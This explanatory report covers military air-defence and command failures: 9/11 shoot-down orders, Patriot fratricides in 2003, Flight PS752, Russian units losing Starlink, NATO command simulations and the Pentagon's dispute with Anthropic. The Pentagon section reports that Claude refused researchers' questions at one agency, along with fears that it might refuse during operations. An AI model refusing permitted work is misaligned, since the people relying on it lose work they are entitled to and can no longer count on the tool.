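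By then, other fighters were flying over Washington under much looser instructions. They came from an Air National Guard wing at Andrews, a base just outside the city. The wing was not part of NORAD's alert force. Its commander, Brigadier General David Wherley, had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters, so he phoned them. An agent relayed instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from the vice president. Wherley interpreted these as "weapons free", meaning that the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot, and his pilots began taking off with these instructions at 10:42. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre had known either.

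There may have been another improvised channel, from the Secret Service to the control tower at Andrews. In the second part of *Rules of Engagement*, Kara describes a recording, labelled 10:04, in which the tower announces that intruders into Washington's airspace will be shot down. That is earlier than the Commission's estimate of when Cheney gave his authorisation. Kara is about 75 per cent sure that the tower supervisor was acting on Secret Service instructions.

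NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not, but the Commission doubted it. The airliner would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the shoot-down order reached the sector, and the Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners. The sector's hesitation after 10:31 therefore made no difference to any of the four hijacked flights, and it may have prevented an accident. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave authority to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

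### What a tool that merges reports might have changed

No AI system merged these reports in 2001, so any judgement about what one would have done is an inference from the record.

AI could have helped most by passing information between the FAA and the sector. Software that read both organisations' data could have alerted the sector to United 93 at 9:34 instead of 10:07. It might also have connected the loss of American 77 with the two hijackings that the Indianapolis controller had not heard about. That could have given the sector half an hour's notice, although its pilots would still have had no authority to shoot. The two organisations would first have had to agree to share their data, and if they had, a permanently open telephone line might have provided many of the same benefits.

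A tool built from past hijackings could also have contained the protocol's assumptions and classified a silent aircraft with no transponder signal as a mechanical failure. Making it more sensitive would have risked more false alarms. Boston Center's staff noticed that both aircraft that hit the towers were Boeing 767s on long flights from Boston, and warned the sector about Delta 1989, which fitted the same description. Nobody had hijacked it, but the sector ordered fighters from two states to intercept it. Software looking for the same pattern would probably have flagged it too.

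The tool's effect on the false report about American 11 would have depended on whether it traced each claim to its origin. If it did, it could have shown that nobody had seen the aircraft on radar since 8:46 and that NORAD's confirmation repeated the FAA's report. If it instead treated each message as separate evidence, it would have found the FAA, the sector, NORAD and the Pentagon in agreement, along with a live flight plan. It could then have told every headquarters with confidence that the destroyed aircraft was still flying. People spread the same error by telephone, but the White House's video conference and the Pentagon's call were separate enough that a mistake in one did not automatically appear in the other.

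Software would have helped least with the confusion over authority. Arnold's message reached the sector's screens without difficulty, but the people there did not know what to do with it. A language model that had seen both versions of the order could have pointed out that the condition for shooting had changed between the White House and the sector, but it could not have determined which version the president meant. It would have had no record of the Andrews fighters unless someone had entered the arrangement made through a Secret Service agent on two telephones. If Rumsfeld had asked such a system at 10:39 whether the pilots had the order, the best-placed source in its records would have been the vice president, who said yes, and only checking for an acknowledgement from the pilots could have shown that he was wrong.

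## Air-defence crews cut off from higher command: Patriot in 2003 and Flight PS752 in 2020

The officers who held back the shoot-down order on 11 September 2001 could telephone the headquarters that had sent it, but a missile crew in the field may have a single radio link to its headquarters and less than a minute to use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that they believed were missiles, killing three airmen. In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran made the same mistake and shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

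### What a Patriot crew sees

Patriot is a U.S. Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The battery's computer follows each object the radar detects as a "track" and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. The crew see each track only as a symbol on a screen. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they directly threaten the battery.

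The computer classifies a track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The codes used over Iraq included the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply, just as a hostile missile would not.

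Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, found in early studies that its software handled unusual situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

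That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response. The Army was very pleased with it after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army kept relying on it, while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people.

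### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The jet was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

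The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself against an anti-radiation missile without asking anyone.

The software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered the many such missiles available around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's descent towards Ali Al Salem fitted those criteria. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising threats more than recognising false alarms.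 Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

The reason the Tornado did not reply is less certain. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF but could not follow them unless they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a power failure might well have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 too.

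The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the software was in charge. The poor connection may explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes. It also left the crew without the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

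Some of the failures happened at levels of command well above the battery. The Tornado was flying the published route at the published speed and height, but whoever wrote the procedure had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a land headquarters in Kuwait commanded the batteries.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but left the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready.

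Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director intended only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. The missile used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and it found and hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

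Isolation does not explain this accident, because the order from headquarters reached the battery without difficulty. The director meant "ready" as an ordinary preparatory order, but the precaution against a second accident had made it an order to fire when the system was in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and believes the crew did not know for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

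### Two engagements out of eleven

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or about 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those nine engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable success.

Patriot crews had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error was likely to happen. Patriot units shot down aircraft on two of the sorties, or about 0.005 per cent.

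The same ratio made a missing IFF reply weak evidence of an enemy. If 1 sortie in 100 had flown with a dead transponder (an invented rate), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The real failure rate may have been higher, since the Board says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq. It had also done so in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

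The Board also found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third criticism was that crews operated Patriot in a largely automatic way. Trusting the software would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people could not keep up, but it was poorly suited to this war.

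Automatic modes also change what a crew can do. Operators who no longer handle engagements themselves must watch for long periods while nothing happens, then work out within seconds what is going on. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help after the accidents described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley argues that such operators need more expertise than their predecessors, since they must know when the software is likely to be wrong, but the Army had trained them in rote drills. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

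Hawley had warned the Army about these problems, so he had a reason to stress that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

### Later reforms, and Aegis

The quickest reform took the decision to fire away from the crews. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask first, so this largely took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

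By then, the Army had added more oversight of decisions to fire. Its courses covered accidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when something unexpected happened. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

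Patriot and Aegis, the U.S. Navy's ship-based air-defence system, can both select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions (ARI, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who also wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, describes how Aegis crews choose between several degrees of automation and decide in advance which kinds of track each will apply to. By Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. An Aegis captain can therefore make more of the decisions before an engagement begins.

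Crews on Aegis ships have made similar mistakes, however. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly shown it climbing. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*. Both aviators ejected safely. The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). The inquiries found much the same problems in Patriot units.

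### Flight PS752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for an American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to strike back. It put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile launchers into positions around Tehran, but kept the city's international airport open.

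One launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, which usually has a crew of three or four. It belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Most of what outsiders know about its crew comes from Iran's final accident report, published in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by officials with access to classified intelligence, quotes that report and examines its claims.

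| Tehran time | Iran's account |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 metres, leaving its heading wrong by 105 degrees |
| 06:07 | The launcher switches from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it and begins to assess it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports it, but the message does not reach the command centre |
| 06:14:39 | With no reply, the operator fires |
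| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

An earlier Iranian report, described by Janes (2020), put the misalignment at 107 degrees and said the crew had failed to realign the launcher with north after moving it. The error would have made an airliner climbing away from the airport in the south-east appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

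The operator was also expecting cruise missiles, partly because higher command had warned of them before the link failed. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told every unit to be vigilant. He said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by the times in Iran's report, 43 seconds passed between the detection and the first launch, 20 of them after the failed message.

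Under the Guards' procedures, the operator had to ask the command centre to verify the target and give permission to fire. Iran says the operator fired without that permission.

### Where Canada disputes Iran's account

Canada's team agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It objected mainly that Iran had blamed one operator for failures that also involved much more senior officials.

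The team doubted Iran's explanation of the misalignment. A Tor that travels by trailer normally powers down and may need realigning afterwards, but one that drives 100 metres under its own power typically does not. The team also questioned whether the misalignment alone could have caused the shoot-down. It would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, although the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude.

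Iran's claim that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before the flight took off seemed even less credible to the team because Iran was on its highest alert. Whether the radar was on affects how much blame belongs to the command centre. Nine other flights had left the airport that morning, four of them after the launcher's supposed move. If the radar was on, those four would probably also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator would probably have asked the command centre about them, which should then have noticed the error. If the radar was off, as Iran's account implies, the centre had far less chance to notice. The team concluded that the centre very likely missed numerous opportunities, but this is an inference from Iran's stated procedures, and no recording of any such conversation is public.

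The account of the failed message is also uncertain. Iran's report says the command centre's recordings do not contain the message, and the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever tried to send it. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network was the cause. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. But it noted that a network failure should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has never said that it did.

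Iran required military approval for each departure, and its report says the military had the flight's details and civilian radar data. The report does not say whether the launcher's crew received any of this information. The launcher may also have been unable to identify airliners by itself, because Russian IFF equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders. Iran had judged the risk of misidentification around Tehran to be low and did not warn airlines.

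According to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021), Iran's final report gave only two paragraphs to the causes, and Ukraine called it a cynical attempt to hide the true causes. Canada was not a neutral judge, since it had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was seeking reparations. It also relied on classified material, which makes some of its conclusions hard to check. But only Iran had the launcher, its recordings and its crew, and it could have settled most of these questions by releasing the evidence.

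### Wrong identity, wrong direction

The Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado, and the crew accepted the result. In Iran, as far as the published evidence shows, the Tor gave a false heading and a person misidentified the aircraft from it. The two failures therefore need different remedies. Narrower classification criteria might have saved the Tornado, but better classification software on the Tor would still have started from a heading that was 105 degrees off. A person or program needed to compare the launcher's tracks with another radar's or with the list of departures.

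Both crews lacked contact with people who had that wider picture. A board of inquiry with access to American witnesses judged that contact would probably have helped in the Tornado case. The benefit is less certain for PS752, because if Canada is right that the command centre had missed the misalignment for hours, it might also have missed it in the last 20 seconds.

The two crews also had different authority to fire. The Patriot crew could fire in self-defence without asking, whereas the Tor operator, according to Iran, needed permission and fired without it at what looked like a cruise missile. The Iranian rule was much like the one the U.S. Air Force imposed on Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown. Such a rule protects friendly aircraft only if a crew that cannot reach its headquarters is willing to hold fire, even when it believes a missile is seconds away.

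### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the U.S. command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation.

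Many people took this to mean ground-based missiles, which made Patriot an obvious comparison. Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted three people familiar with initial reports as saying that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that *Air & Space Forces Magazine* had a similar report from its own sources. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* retells the *Journal*'s account, in which a single fighter launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

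Kuwaiti forces were already tense. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, an Iranian drone had recently hit an American operations centre at a Kuwaiti port, killing six soldiers. A former U.S. Air Force pilot called the shoot-down perplexing because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such incidents.

According to The Daily Beast, a CENTCOM spokesman declined in March to tell *Air & Space Forces Magazine* whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved, citing the open investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, which confirms in broad terms who shot them down but doesn't explain why.

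The published accounts give no sign that AI or an automatic mode played a part in the incident, although New Lines Magazine presented it as a warning about AI in weapons. If the reports about the F/A-18 are correct, a pilot launched the missiles, and the open questions are what that pilot saw, what controllers on the ground said, and whether the F-15Es' IFF was working. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report of a similar case, in which CENTCOM is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December.

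## A supplier cuts the link: Russian forces without Starlink, 2026

The Patriot and Tor crews each lost touch with their own headquarters. In February 2026, Russian units along much of the front in Ukraine lost their best means of communication within days. SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, had stopped serving their terminals at Ukraine's request.

Starlink's satellites fly in low orbit, so a small dish almost anywhere can send and receive live video. Russian forces were not authorised to use Starlink, but The Insider's *No connection* reports that evidence of Russian use emerged in 2024. Buyers imported terminals unofficially and opened accounts in the names of people in third countries.

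Reconnaissance drones sent live pictures through Starlink to command posts, where officers used them to correct artillery fire and guide attack drones. Russian infantry often advanced in small groups through ground that neither side fully held, and commanders used the connection to direct the groups from one position to the next. Some units mounted terminals on horses to get them close to the fighting. A Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that almost "every trench" had been on the same information network.

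From late 2025, a Russian drone centre called Rubikon also published videos of drones hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front, apparently controlled through Starlink. On 27 January 2026, a drone of this kind reportedly struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Ukraine then asked SpaceX to act. By 31 January, terminals no longer worked at speeds above about 90 kilometres an hour, which is slower than the drones fly. SpaceX then limited service in Ukraine to terminals registered with the Ukrainian government.

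Sources disagree about when the whitelist took effect. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) gives 1 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives 5 February. The later date better fits the posts about the outage in TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. Most Ukrainian units had registered in time, but some had not and also lost service.

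### Radios, cables and slow dishes

Many Russian units went back to radios and wired field telephones. The radios were mostly Chinese civilian models that needed repeaters to reach beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. Other units laid fibre-optic cable or set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas, which Ukrainian drones attacked.

Russia's own Yamal satellites were the nearest substitute, but they orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Their dishes were large and expensive, and wind or snow could knock them out of alignment. Soldiers had to look up a code on the internet to aim one. One pro-war channel said the connection could not support a group video call. The Insider's expert expected only the upper levels of command to keep full internet access, leaving everyone below them with voice messages.

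The substitutes also exposed their users. A Ukrainian soldier told BBC News that the Russians' actions became easier to understand once they switched to radio, and that the big dishes often gave away company and battalion command posts. Ukrainian activists offered Russian soldiers a fake service for re-registering their Starlink terminals and collected the details of 2,425 terminals. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front.

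### How much the cut-off mattered

Early Ukrainian claims were sweeping. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, called the loss of Starlink a disaster and said all management of Russian troops had gone down. A drone operator with the callsign Giovanni told the BBC that the Russians had lost about 50 per cent of their offensive capacity, citing fewer assaults and fewer drones.

The published count of assaults gives that estimate little support. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. If OSW's date is right, the fall also began three days before the cut-off.

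Claims about territory are just as uncertain. The Insider calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's data that Ukraine had retaken more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, but also gave a more cautious estimate of 49. A Ukrainian army spokesman denied that there had been a major counter-offensive. Some Ukrainian sources said the Russians had never captured the towns in question. If so, the reported gains partly reflect where analysts had drawn the front line. Over the same days, according to OSW, Russian forces advanced south-east of Sloviansk, took the town of Shakhove and recovered parts of Kupiansk. Those advances make it unlikely that Russian command had collapsed along the whole front.

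Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area where it gained ground, and some of its soldiers pointed to the weather and planned troop rotations. Others saw little change. NATO officials nevertheless linked the gains directly to Starlink.

Russian officials said that losing Starlink had no effect. One claimed that only a few units had used it, mainly to mislead the enemy. Russian pro-war bloggers contradicted them, and one wrote that control in some sectors had fallen back to its 2022 level. The bloggers' accounts are more credible than the denial because the bloggers did not want to flatter Ukraine, although some of those complaining were also asking for donations to buy equipment.

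The best evidence concerns drones and video. A Ukrainian source in the east reported that Russian forces were flying far fewer reconnaissance missions and had trouble getting pictures to command posts, and Rubikon stopped publishing videos of strikes deep behind the front. The speed limit might explain the end of those strikes even without the whitelist. The loss of live video at command posts probably helped Ukraine locally, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the extra Ukrainian troops.

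Russian units soon began to recover. On 9 February, Beskrestnov said that Russia had started mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites. Its drone crews were also making more use of mesh networks, in which each device relays signals for the others. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its command arrangements, and Giovanni had "no doubt they will adapt".

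### Experiments with broken links

A NATO research group had already tested how different kinds of organisation cope with poor communications. The group's *C2 Agility* combines six computer simulations in which software agents played the people. In three of them, the agents had to work out the who, what, where and when of a terrorist attack from facts scattered among them. The other three simulated stabilising a failing state, clearing insurgents from a city and protecting ships from pirates.

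The researchers gave these tasks to several kinds of organisation, then made conditions worse. In one version of the terrorist problem, they cut zero, one or two of the communication links. In other simulations, they delayed messages, lost some of them or removed a participating organisation. Each organisation's score, from 0 to 1, is its average success across all the conditions.

| Type of organisation | How its parts work together | Estimated average, all simulations | Simulation with broken links |
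|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Each part acts alone | 0.09 | Not tested |
| De-conflicted | They divide up the work to avoid interfering with one another | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Coordinated | They link some of their plans | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Collaborative | They share one plan and much of their information | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Edge | Everyone can share information and take decisions | 0.59 | 0.55 |

A traditional military hierarchy is closest to the de-conflicted type. The simulation behind the last column also varied the difficulty of the problem and the amount of irrelevant information, so its scores do not isolate the effect of broken links. On average, a less networked organisation did at least as well as the most networked one in about 35 per cent of the conditions.

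Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space*, looked for the reason. They expected bad conditions to disrupt the networked organisations' normal way of working less than the others', but found no consistent difference. The networked organisations started with so much sharing that they still had plenty after the disruption. The strongest predictor of success was how widely an organisation spread the authority to decide. After controlling for that and for how widely information spread, more frequent contact was associated with slightly lower scores, though the result was statistically weak. The researchers suggest that beyond some point, extra messages mostly cause delay and work.

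*C2 Approaches* (Alberts, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) compares agents who only posted facts on shared websites with agents who also sent them directly to one another. In the more networked organisations, direct messages could overwhelm people's inboxes, and posting alone then worked better. When the network was damaged, however, the duplicate messages helped information get through. Manso, a member of the NATO group, found that the coordinated organisation achieved the most for its effort.

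Trials with people support the same conclusion, though they did not test broken links specifically. *C2 Agility* (Alberts, 2015) reports 14 trials in which edge teams averaged 0.193 for correctness and hierarchies averaged 0.025. The edge teams also made fewer errors, though both groups did badly.

These results only partly fit the Russian case. Software agents do not get frightened, and the simulation that broke links removed at most two, while Russian units lost a service that many of them shared. Russian units had also shared information widely, but they may not have spread the authority to decide, since commanders used the video to steer small assault groups. The simulations suggest that groups used to such close direction would suffer most when the video stopped, but there are no comparable figures from the front to test this.

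### Graceful degradation

On 13 November 1942, three months after the defeat at Savo Island, the American cruiser *San Francisco* fought a Japanese force in the same waters. *Graceful Degradation* (Czarnecki and Chamberlain, 2013) describes how a shell hit the bridge and the senior surviving officer moved command to a backup post called Battle Two. Another shell disabled that post, so command went back to the bridge, which the Japanese then hit again. Even without electronic communications, the acting commander regained control of the engines and steering, and the gun crews kept firing under their own direction. The ship took 45 hits and survived.

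The *San Francisco* degraded gracefully, losing capacity roughly in proportion to the damage instead of failing all at once. Czarnecki and Chamberlain say graceful degradation depends on equipment, procedures and people together. The ship had a second command post and guns that could fire without central direction. The procedures set out where command should go next, and the surviving officers knew how to carry them out.

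Backups can run all the time, like a second radio link that carries the same messages, or stand idle until needed. Both cost money and can look wasteful, so an organisation that aims only for efficiency tends to remove them. One Russian blogger gave a similar explanation for the trouble in February, saying that Starlink had been easier than launching satellites, laying cable or making wide use of digital radios, so Russia had too little of its own to fall back on.

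### When the screens still look normal

The officers of the *San Francisco* knew they had lost the bridge, and Russian officers could see that their video had stopped, but a headquarters that uses AI may get no such warning that something has failed.

Suppose the invented brigade's software sends questions to a large language model in a distant data centre and keeps a smaller model on the brigade's computers as a backup. When jamming cuts the link, the software switches to the smaller model. Answers still appear in the same window and sound just as confident, but they are more likely to miss something important. An officer who does not know about the switch has no reason to check them more carefully.

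The brigade may also lose fresh data. Its map still shows an enemy column where the last report placed it. If the column keeps moving at 40 kilometres an hour, it will be about 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes. Software that summarises the map will describe the old position as current, and a planning tool will then send a company to the wrong place.

A neighbouring brigade with a working link can see where the column really is. The two headquarters believe they are looking at the same map, so neither thinks to mention the column's position to the other. Each may then plan around something the other does not intend to do. The disagreement could last longer than with paper maps, because officers who know their maps differ have a reason to telephone.

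NATO argues that commanders need to know the state of their communications and computers to choose a suitable way to command. For the invented brigade, that would mean showing how old each report is, which model wrote an answer, and when the map last matched the neighbour's. NORAD's test messages had a similar purpose in 1980, until a faulty chip turned them into false warnings. Such an indicator therefore has to be simple enough for people to check.

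### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An armed force can also depend on a company that supplies it willingly and under contract. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in June 2024 that it was the first to deploy the most advanced kind of AI model on classified U.S. government networks. By 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude within Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report based on the BBC's sources, says Claude helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

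The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* by Harris and Cho. The company said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance violated Americans' rights. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

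The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates. But Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version once it was in use.

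The Pentagon's fear was broadly reasonable, since SpaceX had just shown that a company could change what worked on a battlefield. But an open refusal is easier to handle than an outdated map or a silent switch to a weaker model, because the user notices it immediately and can use an alternative if one exists.

Replacing Claude was slow. The opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) says that Pentagon users resisted the change and estimated that recertification could take 12 to 18 months. The department missed its end-of-August deadline. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. The department then confirmed that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The BBC's sources said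 that staff were still using Claude the week before that confirmation, and that Claude had supported operations against Iran.

The removal took longer than Hegseth had ordered but less time than the users had predicted. The department's statement does not show whether the replacements work as well as what they replaced. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools cannot simply be plugged in and can be hard to remove.

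The legal dispute continues. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority held that this law covers a supplier that poses a risk without intending harm. Seventeen former national security officials then filed a brief urging the full court to reconsider, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

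Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

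The Pentagon now has agreements with several other AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it should be less exposed to a dispute with any one of them. Switching in a crisis would still be difficult if the staff had worked with only one model, because two models can summarise the same reports differently and instructions written for one may work badly with another. A second model is a dependable backup only if the staff have already practised with it, just as the *San Francisco*'s officers had to know how to use Battle Two before they needed it.

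## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran. One was Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, with children inside. Central Command, the American headquarters that ran the campaign, had the military's main AI targeting software, but its record of the building was wrong. No published account mentions jamming or a lost connection at the headquarters.

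Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

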